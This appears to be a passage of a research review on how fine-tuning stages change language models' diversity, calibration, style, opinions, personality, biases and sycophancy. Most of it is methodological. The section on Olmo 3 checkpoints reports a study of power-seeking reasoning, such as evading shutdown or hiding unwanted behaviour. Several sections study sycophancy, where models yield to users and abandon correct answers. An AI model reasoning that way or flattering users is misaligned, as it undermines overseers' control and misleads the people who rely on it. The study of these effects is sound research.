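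Inferring that variety is lost because one method failed to restore it is also risky. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Its main evidence is that variety didn't return when the Think models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. That rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but a reworded prompt might have worked. Showing a loss requires trying several methods on both models and finding that the instruct model can't produce answers that its base model still can.

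### Confidence

After fine-tuning, a model can give the same answers as before but with too much confidence. In this invented example, the base and tuned models answer the same 100 two-option questions and get the same 69 right.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Base model's confidence | Instruct model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60 | 45 (75%) | 75% | 95% |
| Harder | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60% | 80% |

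Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

The base model's error is zero. The instruct model's is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.20. D for accuracy is zero, while D for calibration error is +0.20. (A low error isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that claimed 69% on every question would also score zero, and nobody could tell its good answers from its bad ones.)

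Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning makes models less well calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, while RLHF models appeared overconfident. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which gave a calibration error on part of MMLU of 0.007 before fine-tuning and 0.074 after. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison because they don't have access to the base model.

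Kadavath and colleagues also found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration. In the example, that temperature lowers 95% to 76% and 80% to 64%, and reduces the calibration error from 0.20 to about 0.02. The order of the options doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. If a single temperature corrects the calibration, fine-tuning has changed the scale of the model's confidence but kept the information about which answers are more likely to be right. The researcher has to choose the temperature using a separate set of questions to avoid fitting the correction to the test.

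Adjusting the temperature can't undo a change in how a model ranks answers. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether models give higher probability to sentences about plausible events than implausible ones. Both base and instruct models did so to a substantial degree, though less reliably than people. Instruction tuning sometimes weakened this preference, which suggests that fine-tuning can make the probabilities themselves less informative. The test didn't measure calibration, because the probabilities didn't express confidence that an answer was correct.

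Newer work often asks the model to state its confidence in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of RLHF models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Base and instruct models differ in how well they follow such a request, so a fair comparison needs the token probabilities too. Leng, Huang and colleagues traced verbal overconfidence to reward models that gave higher scores to confident answers regardless of quality, and proposed in 2025 to correct the reward during training. Janiak and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may also explain why temperature had so little effect on their models' factual accuracy, since moderate changes in temperature rarely change the output when one answer has nearly all the probability.

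### Writing style

Style is easier to measure than confidence because a program can count how often a word or construction appears per 1,000 words. Choosing comparable texts is difficult, since a base model asked for an essay may write a forum thread instead.

Reinhart and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a 2025 PNAS study. They gave models the openings of human-written texts and compared the continuations with what the people had written next, using a long-established set of grammatical and rhetorical features. The instruct models differed from the human writers more than the base models did. They used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door", at two to five times the human rate. Larger models showed the differences as well. Readers can overlook a construction like this in any single text, and a count of favourite words would not detect it.

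Lamba reports in *The Optionality Trap* that Juzek and Ward found it hard to explain ChatGPT's overuse of words such as "delve" by its architecture or training data alone, and thought fine-tuning might play a role. Lamba also cites measurements of em dash use that range from zero in some Llama configurations to more than nine per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1. This range suggests that developers' choices matter, but separating the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining data requires comparing base and fine-tuned versions of the same model.

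One paper with matched pairs, Mahapatra's *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), reports that fine-tuning makes no difference. Mahapatra counted 24 features, from semicolons to headings, in essays that models wrote on 15 topics. The abstract mentions 17 models, but the results cover 13, including four base–instruct pairs. For each feature, Mahapatra divided the model's rate by the rate in a sample of human text, then averaged these ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the human sample does.

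| Pair | Base average | Instruct average | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The figures don't support Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training isn't the cause of the "AI voice". The conclusion is based on no p-value being below 0.25, but a high p-value means only that the test couldn't rule out chance, and three of the four averages more than doubled. The test was also unlikely to detect a change, because a few extreme ratios dominate the averages. In the OLMo instruct model, the ratio for headings was about 2,097, more than a hundred times the average for the other features, and it accounts for more than four fifths of the model's overall average. An outlier that large adds so much variation that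 the test could miss almost any change.

The extreme ratios come largely from very low rates in the human text used for comparison. Mahapatra compared OLMo with human text from Dolma and the other models with human text from the Pile, where headings are about 800 times more common. Measured against the Pile, the OLMo model's rate of headings would be about 2.6 times the human level instead of 2,097 times.

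The one apparent decrease also depends on a single phrase. The Llama 3.1 8B base model has the highest ratio for "delve into" of any model, about 178, but the phrase is so rare in the Pile that this amounts to only one use in roughly 9,000 tokens. Without "delve into", the base model's average falls to about 5.2 and the instruct model's would be at least 7.3, so this pair would show an increase too.

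The base model's frequent use of "delve into" shows that a supposed mark of fine-tuning can appear before fine-tuning starts, possibly because the pretraining data contains ChatGPT text. Mahapatra reasonably points out that people mostly ask chat models for explanations, and explanatory text contains more headings and lists than human writing as a whole. But both models in a pair received the same essay prompts, so the choice of topics doesn't by itself explain a difference between them.

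A comparison of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is more informative if it reports each feature's rate in both models, rather than one average ratio, and treats the 15 topics as the sample. Researchers can then check whether headings became more common on nearly every topic or whether a few essays account for the whole increase.

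## Measuring changes in opinions, personality and judgement

Opinions, personality and judgement are harder to measure than the use of headings, which a program can count. Researchers have to infer these traits from answers to questions that pollsters and psychologists wrote for people. A difference between two models' answers shows a change in the trait only if the questions measure the same thing in both models.

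### From answers to a trait score

A personality questionnaire consists of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", which the respondent rates from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The trait score is the average rating. Good questionnaires also include reversed items, such as "I keep in the background", where agreement means less of the trait. The researcher converts a rating *r* on these items to 6 − *r* before averaging.

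Suppose a base model rates both of these statements 3 and its instruct model rates both 4. D for extraversion is +1 on the first statement alone. With the reversed item included, the instruct model scores (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, and D is 0. Fine-tuning has made the model agree more readily, which is not evidence of a change in extraversion.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applies the same idea to yes-or-no questions. The researcher asks whether the model approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let *p₊* be the probability of "yes" to the first question and *p₋* the probability of "no" to the second, so that both answers favour the action. Then

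stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and bias = p₊ − p₋.

A negative bias is a pull towards "no". Here is an invented pair:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you approve?" | "No" to "Do you oppose?" | Stance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Instruct | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.40 |

Fine-tuning left the model's stance unchanged but made it more likely to answer "no" to either question. A researcher who asked only the first question would therefore report that fine-tuning lowered approval by 20 points, while one who asked only the second would report a 20-point rise.

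People answering surveys tend to agree too readily, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite tendency in models. Rewording a neutral A-or-B question as a yes-or-no question in English increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. When the question was about disagreeing, which reversed the meaning of "no", all but one model still answered "no" more often.

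Reversing the question doesn't show what causes the bias. Huang tested ten recent instruct models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, independently varying the wording, the printed order of the options and their labels. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing. Huang tested no base models, so none of these figures is a value of D, but they do show that two models can have the same yes–no bias for different reasons.

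Huang also measured stance without yes-or-no questions, by having the models rate how acceptable each course of action was and subtracting one rating from the other. These scores typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across logically equivalent versions, whereas the yes–no biases reached 0.9 on the same scale. Free-text decisions, classified by a second model, agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). Ratings are probably more practical for a base model, which may drift off topic when asked for a free-text decision.

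A model may act differently from how it describes itself, even if its answers are perfectly consistent. If an instruct model scores higher than its base model on agreeableness, a researcher could have both play a buyer in a simulated negotiation and check whether the instruct model concedes more. The game results of Shapira and colleagues can't provide this kind of check, because their models predicted other people's moves rather than playing the games.

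### Opinions

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) is the best-known study of models' opinions before and after training on human feedback, though the models it tested are now several generations old. It put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the models' answer probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

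Survey options usually have an order, so a model that answers "a fair amount" when people answer "a great deal" should count as closer than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. For *N* options in order, it is the sum of the differences between the running totals *F* of the two distributions:

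W = Σ | F_model(k) − F_people(k) |, and match = 1 − W / (N − 1).

They then averaged the match over all questions. In this invented example, a question has four options:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Instruct model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

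For the base model, the running totals differ by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, so *W* is 0.50 and the match is 1 − 0.50/3. The instruct model always gives the most popular answer, yet it scores worse than a base model whose answers might be random. A lower match can therefore mean that fine-tuning changed the model's opinions, made its answers less varied, or both.

Both seem to have happened to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early RLHF model. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers came close to what liberals and moderates would say if each group gave only its most common answer. The next table uses Santurkar and colleagues' results to show the match with liberals and with very conservative people. The last column shows how much the model's lean towards liberals (the first match minus the second) grew.

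| Base and tuned model | Match with liberals | Match with the very conservative | Change in lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada, text-ada-001 | 0.798 → 0.696 | 0.811 → 0.702 | +0.007 |
| davinci, text-davinci-001 | 0.774 → 0.715 | 0.772 → 0.697 | +0.016 |
| davinci, text-davinci-002 | 0.774 → 0.767 | 0.772 → 0.734 | +0.031 |
| davinci, text-davinci-003 | 0.774 → 0.721 | 0.772 → 0.661 | +0.058 |
| j1-grande, j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.786 → 0.788 | 0.805 → 0.778 | +0.029 |

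The lean grew in every row, but OpenAI's tuned models all moved away from both groups, and moved further from the very conservative group than from liberals. The lean also varied by topic, with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 closer to conservatives on religion.

Three rows of the table share a base model, so the table contains fewer independent pairs than rows. How the paired models are related is also uncertain, because OpenAI never published exactly how davinci and its successors differ, and Santurkar and colleagues note that j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning.

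Developers probably didn't intend to give the models a political lean. They tend to encourage chat models not to take sides on contentious issues, though the tuned models rarely declined to answer these multiple-choice questions, with refusal rates as low as 1–2%. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the labellers described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none of those labellers were over 65, and the tuned models matched that age group poorly. But the base models also matched it poorly, so the choice of labellers can't be the whole explanation.

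Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and answer orders and reported that their results held. That is hard to reconcile with the near-even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found in base models. An even split best matches the group whose members disagree most among themselves, whatever they believe. This could partly explain why the base models appeared close to moderate and poorer Americans. It is a less plausible explanation for text-davinci-003's results, because that model's answers were far from even. Publishing each group's match with an exactly even split beside the two models' scores would show how much of the base model's result remains to be explained.

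The same baseline would help interpret a newer finding. Shapira and colleagues cite Suh and colleagues (2025), who found that aligned models were much worse than base models at predicting the distribution of people's opinions without worked examples. This agrees with the overall fall in match for OpenAI's models, but fits less well with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' census results, where the base models' near-even splits showed little knowledge of the population. Predicting the public's answers is also a different task from giving an opinion, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

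Ryan, Held and Yang looked beyond American opinion in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). They compared models before and after alignment fine-tuning on English dialects, on other languages, and on opinions from and about countries around the world. Fine-tuning created disparities between dialects and between countries' opinions, but improved performance in several languages. Developers may well have wanted the language gains, but it's very unlikely that anyone wanted a model to favor the opinions of one country's public over another's.

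### Personality

Most personality studies of language models use the Big Five, which describes a person by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists judge a Big Five questionnaire by its reliability (whether items for the same trait give consistent results) and its validity (whether the scores agree with other evidence of the trait).

Serapio-García and colleagues applied these standards to language models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They found stronger evidence of reliability and validity in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. This is a problem for calculating D. If the base model's extraversion score is mostly noise, subtracting it from the instruction-tuned model's reliable score doesn't measure the change in extraversion.

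A more reliable score does not necessarily mean that the model has more of a personality. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained models on about 2,100 essays by people whose Big Five traits were known. Each writer counted as high or low on each trait, which gives 32 possible profiles. Before and after training, the models answered a standard questionnaire in three formats, replying with numbers, words or letters. The prompt told them which profile to adopt.

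Training reduced the spread of the answers by roughly 15% to 33% in every model. But the trained models reproduced all five traits of an assigned profile in at most two of the 32 cases, and guessing would do so in one. The best result, three out of 32, came from Gemma 7B before any of this training. The smaller spread isn't clearly an improvement, because Rajput and colleagues calculated it over all 32 profiles, and a model that had started to give similar answers for every profile would also show a smaller spread.

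The models were trained on essays, which isn't alignment fine-tuning, and one of them, GPT-3.5, was already a chat model. The experiment therefore doesn't measure D for any pair. Still, it gives a reason not to treat steadier answers from an instruct model as evidence that fine-tuning gave it a character.

Rajput and colleagues cite several earlier papers that cast doubt on using human questionnaires with models, mainly because the scores change when the prompt is reworded. A deeper objection is that a model's rating has no corresponding behaviour. The statement about parties works for people because those who agree with it also behave differently at parties, but a language model doesn't go to parties. The five traits also come from how people's answers to different items correlate, and a model's answers might correlate differently. A researcher can check this by giving both models the questionnaire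 under many prompts and testing whether the items for each trait rise and fall together. If they do so only in the instruct model, the two models' scores don't measure the same thing.

Some of the measured changes would also follow directly from what the model was trained to do. A developer who trains a model to be patient and helpful should expect it to rate itself as agreeable and conscientious. A shift in openness or neuroticism would more likely be a side effect, provided it still appears when the questionnaire items are reversed and the answer format is changed.

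### Judgement

Decision problems test a model's judgement without requiring it to describe itself. The researcher writes two versions of a problem that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the choice, and checks whether the model's choice changes. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Instructed to Bias* to test for three biases that psychologists have documented in people.

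One is the certainty effect, the excessive attraction of a sure thing:

| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Treatment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

The treatment multiplies both chances by four. If *u* is how much the chooser values a prize, and winning nothing has a value of zero, A is better in the control version when

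0.20 u(4000) > 0.25 u(3000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives the condition for A to be better in the treatment version. A cautious person can reasonably choose B both times, but many people switch from A to B, which is inconsistent.

The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chooses B, minus the share of control prompts on which it does. Itzhak and colleagues used 504 treatment prompts and 336 control prompts. With invented answers, the calculation is as follows:

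| Model | B in control | B in treatment | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 168 of 336 (50%) | 252 of 504 (50%) | 0.00 |
| Instruct | 84 of 336 (25%) | 378 of 504 (75%) | +0.50 |

So D is +0.50.

In the decoy effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that original option more popular. Itzhak and colleagues scored this effect separately for decoys that favour the cheaper product and those that favour the more expensive one. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The control arguments use made-up words so beliefs can't affect the judgement.

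| Bias | davinci → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy for cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy for more expensive product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

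The score rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although two of the rises, T5's on the certainty effect and Mistral's on the cheaper decoy, were not statistically significant. In the exception, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so its score had no room to rise.

The base models' low bias scores are hard to interpret, because a model can score low either by choosing rationally or by ignoring what the options say. In the decoy test, davinci nearly always chose the last option. Itzhak and colleagues used every order of the options, so the favoured product came last in half of the two-option control prompts and a third of the three-option treatment prompts. A model that always picks the last option would score 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, very close to davinci's actual scores. On the certainty test, it would score exactly zero.

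Changes in belief bias are similarly hard to interpret, because among the three GPT-3 models, the ones that were better at logic were also more biased. A model must be able to follow an argument before a believable conclusion can sway it from the correct judgement, so some of the increase in bias may be a by-product of greater skill. But greater skill doesn't always come with more bias, since GPT-4 was both more accurate and less biased than text-davinci-003 on these arguments.

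Itzhak and colleagues varied the wording, products and prices, so the results don't depend on a single phrasing. But they scored the base models by the probability of each permitted answer and the instruct models by the text they wrote, and Mistral Instruct also received its chat template and an instruction to answer briefly, so the models differed in test format as well as training. When the prompt included a few unrelated worked examples, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the instruct model's 0.29 without examples. The examples also raised the instruct model's score, and the other base models' scores stayed low, so this doesn't refute the result, but it makes the +0.26 for Mistral a poor estimate of what fine-tuning added.

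Developers presumably didn't intend to teach models the certainty effect, so these biases are good candidates for side effects. The evidence comes from three model families, and OpenAI's versions may differ in undisclosed ways besides fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of such results, concluding that pretraining shapes cognitive biases far more than instruction tuning does.

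### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases that could matter to someone asking a chatbot for advice. In the first of four studies, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several chat models. Both groups showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, but it was stronger in the models.

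People and models differed most clearly in choices about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. This difference would not show up in a single figure for altruism. Altruism may well be a result of training for helpfulness, so the models' sensitivity to whether action is required is a more convincing example of a side effect.

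The second bias is a tendency to answer "no". A model may answer no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The first "no" could be omission bias, since it means doing nothing, but the second means acting. Researchers need to ask both questions to tell the two biases apart. 404 Media reports that in a later study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

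To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 base model, its chat version, and Centaur, a version that other researchers fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the other two did not.

Including Centaur makes this comparison stronger than one between a base and an instruct model alone. A base model that doesn't commit to either answer will show no omission bias and no bias towards answering "no", much as davinci showed no certainty effect. Centaur was trained to choose answers in experiments, so this explanation is less likely to apply to it. Its result also suggests that something in chat training, rather than fine-tuning in general, causes the biases. But the comparison still covers only one base–instruct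 pair from one developer. If Meta rewarded caution, the omission bias could be an intended change that went too far. The bias towards "no" is very unlikely to have been intended, because it makes the model's advice depend on how the user phrases the question.

Cheung and colleagues controlled for wording more carefully than most researchers, but models' moral judgements are also sensitive to details the team wasn't studying. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements are unreliable.

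Newer chat models don't all lean towards "no". Huang tested models on some of the dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' work and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very strongly biased towards the word "no", while its successor, Sonnet 5, had the largest bias towards "yes" of any model tested. Chat training may well create this kind of bias, but its direction seems to depend on how the model is trained.

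## Finding which part of the training caused a change

Nobody outside Anthropic can find out which part of the training reversed the lean between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Outsiders can try to find out for open models, but D alone isn't enough because it combines the effects of all the training stages.

A researcher can look for the part of the training that caused a change in three ways. They can measure the trait at the checkpoint saved after each training stage, suppress one thing the finished model has learned, or train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the part being tested. Each method supports a stronger causal claim than the one before it, but the third tends to least resemble a developer's actual training process.

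### Following a trait through the stages

For a recipe with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, D splits exactly into three stage differences:

D = [T(SFT) − T(base)] + [T(DPO) − T(SFT)] + [T(final) − T(DPO)].

Anyone can compute all three from the public stage checkpoints of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* does this for variety of meaning across 15 tasks. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety.

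| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two models end with nearly the same variety, but someone who had only the Think checkpoints would attribute the whole loss to SFT, and someone who had only the Instruct checkpoints would attribute a third of it to DPO. The Instruct row is also misleading about SFT, because Instruct's chat SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. SFT therefore lowered variety in Think and raised it in Instruct, probably because Think learned from the reasoning of just two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider mix of sources.

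The theory that the reinforcement learning objective destroys variety can't explain the Think model, whose entire net loss of variety was already there after SFT. The RL-Zero models, whose only fine-tuning was reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

SFT is also the most likely source of some other traits. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice to the Olmo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic change at DPO or reinforcement learning, so the difference between Think and Instruct may come from SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3 learned from its SFT data through the later training stages. Those stages strengthened some quirks and weakened others but generally didn't remove them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would strengthen.

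Some of these changes are improvements. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that Olmo 3's explanations of its own answers became more useful for predicting its behaviour over the course of fine-tuning. The exception was Instruct's chat SFT, which made them less useful.

The rate of a behaviour can also rise and then fall within one training stage, which checkpoints from the start and end of the stage won't show. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 scenarios to Olmo 3 7B Think after SFT, after DPO and at 14 checkpoints during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o marked the answers that contained power-seeking reasoning, such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. The share of marked answers was 25.0% after SFT, 38.2% after DPO, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 11.8% in the released model. Comparing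 only the SFT checkpoint with the released model would show a fall of 13 points, but not that the share had nearly doubled in between.

I would be a mistake to lean hard on the individual figures, though.

Between SFT and DPO, 18 scenarios became marked and 8 stopped being marked, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The fall from SFT to the release is less likely to be due to chance. Over that period, 13 scenarios stopped being marked and 3 became marked, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. A Think model reasons before it answers, so if its reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning, part of the late fall might come from answers that were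 cut off before they reached the judge. Since they didn't test the base model, their figures split up the later part of D but don't give D itself.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

Researchers have followed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, more closely than most traits, and they place its growth at different stages.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much a user's stated stance shifts a model towards agreement. This effect grew during post-training in all four open pipelines. The sharpest rise was during DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, from 19 to 42 points.

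Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, point to reinforcement learning instead. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong, and measured how much each hint raised the probability of the wrong option. The effect grew between the DPO checkpoint and the final checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The exception was the 70B Tülu model, where reinforcement learning changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model.

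*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports that most sycophancy is present before alignment fine-tuning begins. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user either disagree or say something neutral. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 0.59 soon after the start of midtraining, when instruction data enters the mix. Fine-tuning then reduced this effect in Instruct and increased it in Think, by roughly 0.15 or less.

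These results needn't conflict, because moral verdicts and exam questions are different tests, and the models and prompts differ too. The question format also matters a great deal. When Gupta and colleagues tested base and aligned models in chat format, fine-tuning seemed to make four of six model families more likely to abandon a correct answer. But four of the six base models could barely answer correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, fine-tuning significantly lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers in four families. A trait can therefore seem to come from a training stage that only taught the model to answer in the test's format.

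Huang and Cai also found a change at the level of single questions that averages don't show. They tried to predict which questions the released Tülu 3 8B model would yield on under pressure. After accounting for how the model answered without pressure, predictions using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predictions using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Fine-tuning may therefore largely determine which questions a model yields on, even if it barely changes how much the model yields overall.

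### Why the order of stages limits the inference

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its comparisons between training stages "observational contrasts", and the term fits all the results above. Each comparison shows what happened when a stage started from a particular checkpoint. The same stage might have had a different effect from another checkpoint, just as DPO had different effects in the two Olmo 3 models.

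Testing this directly requires running the stages in more than one order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with three base models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained the models on survey questions where two groups of Americans disagree, controlled what share of the answers came from each group, and checked whether the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. Of the five sequences they tried, SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least. When they swapped the last two stages, the exaggeration stayed strong.

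Liu and colleagues suggest why reinforcement learning has only a small effect when it follows DPO. Their reinforcement learning method compares the rewards of several answers that the model samples for one question. After DPO, the model is so confident that most samples are the same, which leaves little to compare. If they are right, the small effect is partly a result of DPO.

They also found that a stage can preserve a lean without creating one. When a model already favoured one group, a second round of SFT on balanced data removed the lean, but DPO on the same balanced data left it almost where it was. A stage difference near zero therefore doesn't show that another method would have left the trait alone. (Opinions were what Liu and colleagues set out to train, so these are order effects on a target. I see no reason in their explanation why an untargeted trait would be exempt.)

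The name of a training stage, such as SFT, also covers both a method and a dataset. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the two by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models themselves. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 0.38. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The datasets' makers wanted to teach instruction following, so this is a fairly clear case of a side effect with a known source.

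Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that it causes "minimal to no value drift" seems too strong, though, because on climate change one preference method raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

The chosen and rejected answers in the popular datasets mostly take the same stance, so Bhatia and colleagues ran a follow-up using pairs that take opposite stances. When the chosen answers supported immigration, DPO shifted Llama 3 3B's support by 0.53, while PPO didn't shift it at all. DPO's earlier weak effect on opinions therefore came largely from the data. PPO's penalty for drifting kept the model near its SFT stance even when the data favored a different one.

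Even with the data fixed, which part of the training appears responsible for a change can depend on whether the researcher measures the model's output or its internal activity. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested whether a poster's job affects how readily a fact-checking model accepts their claim. SFT reversed a slight leniency towards people in lower-status jobs. The gap in the model's answers then stayed the same size, while the corresponding internal signal roughly doubled between SFT and the final model. SFT therefore accounts for all of the change in the answers but only about half of the final internal signal.

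Gupta and colleagues intervened on the checkpoints as well as comparing them. They worked with attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they replaced the DPO checkpoint's patterns in six middle layers with the final checkpoint's, then did the reverse. For hints that suggest an answer, each swap moved the model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. In Tülu, some of the first control swaps moved it about as far because they included a layer that passes the hint on. Once the team excluded that layer, none of the new random swaps moved it more than 30% of the way. This is good evidence of where in the network the change is, but it doesn't identify the prompts or rewards that caused it.

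### Suppressing learned refusal

Suppressing one component of a finished model avoids the problem of stage order. Both versions have the same weights, training data and seed, and differ only in whether that component is suppressed.

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study which things a model credits with a mind. Developers often train chat models not to claim consciousness, and Kim and colleagues suspected that this training also affects what models say about animals, nature and God. They suppressed learned refusal in three instruct models and asked each to answer questions such as "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" on a scale from 0 to 10. They had asked 500 Americans most of the same questions in 2023.

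When refusal was suppressed, the average score for animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59, towards the human mean of 6.25. The models' score for their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77. Belief in God and in the supernatural also increased. Scores on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want, changed by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points, neither of which was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning makes models less likely to attribute minds to non-human things in general, but leaves social reasoning intact.

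The averages support that reading better than the results for individual models do. Each cell in this table shows the score before and after suppression, and the scores for the model itself are averages over five questions.

| Mind attributed to | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | All three | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.23 → 6.63 | 3.02 → 5.99 | 2.92 → 4.12 | 4.04 → 5.59 | 6.25 |
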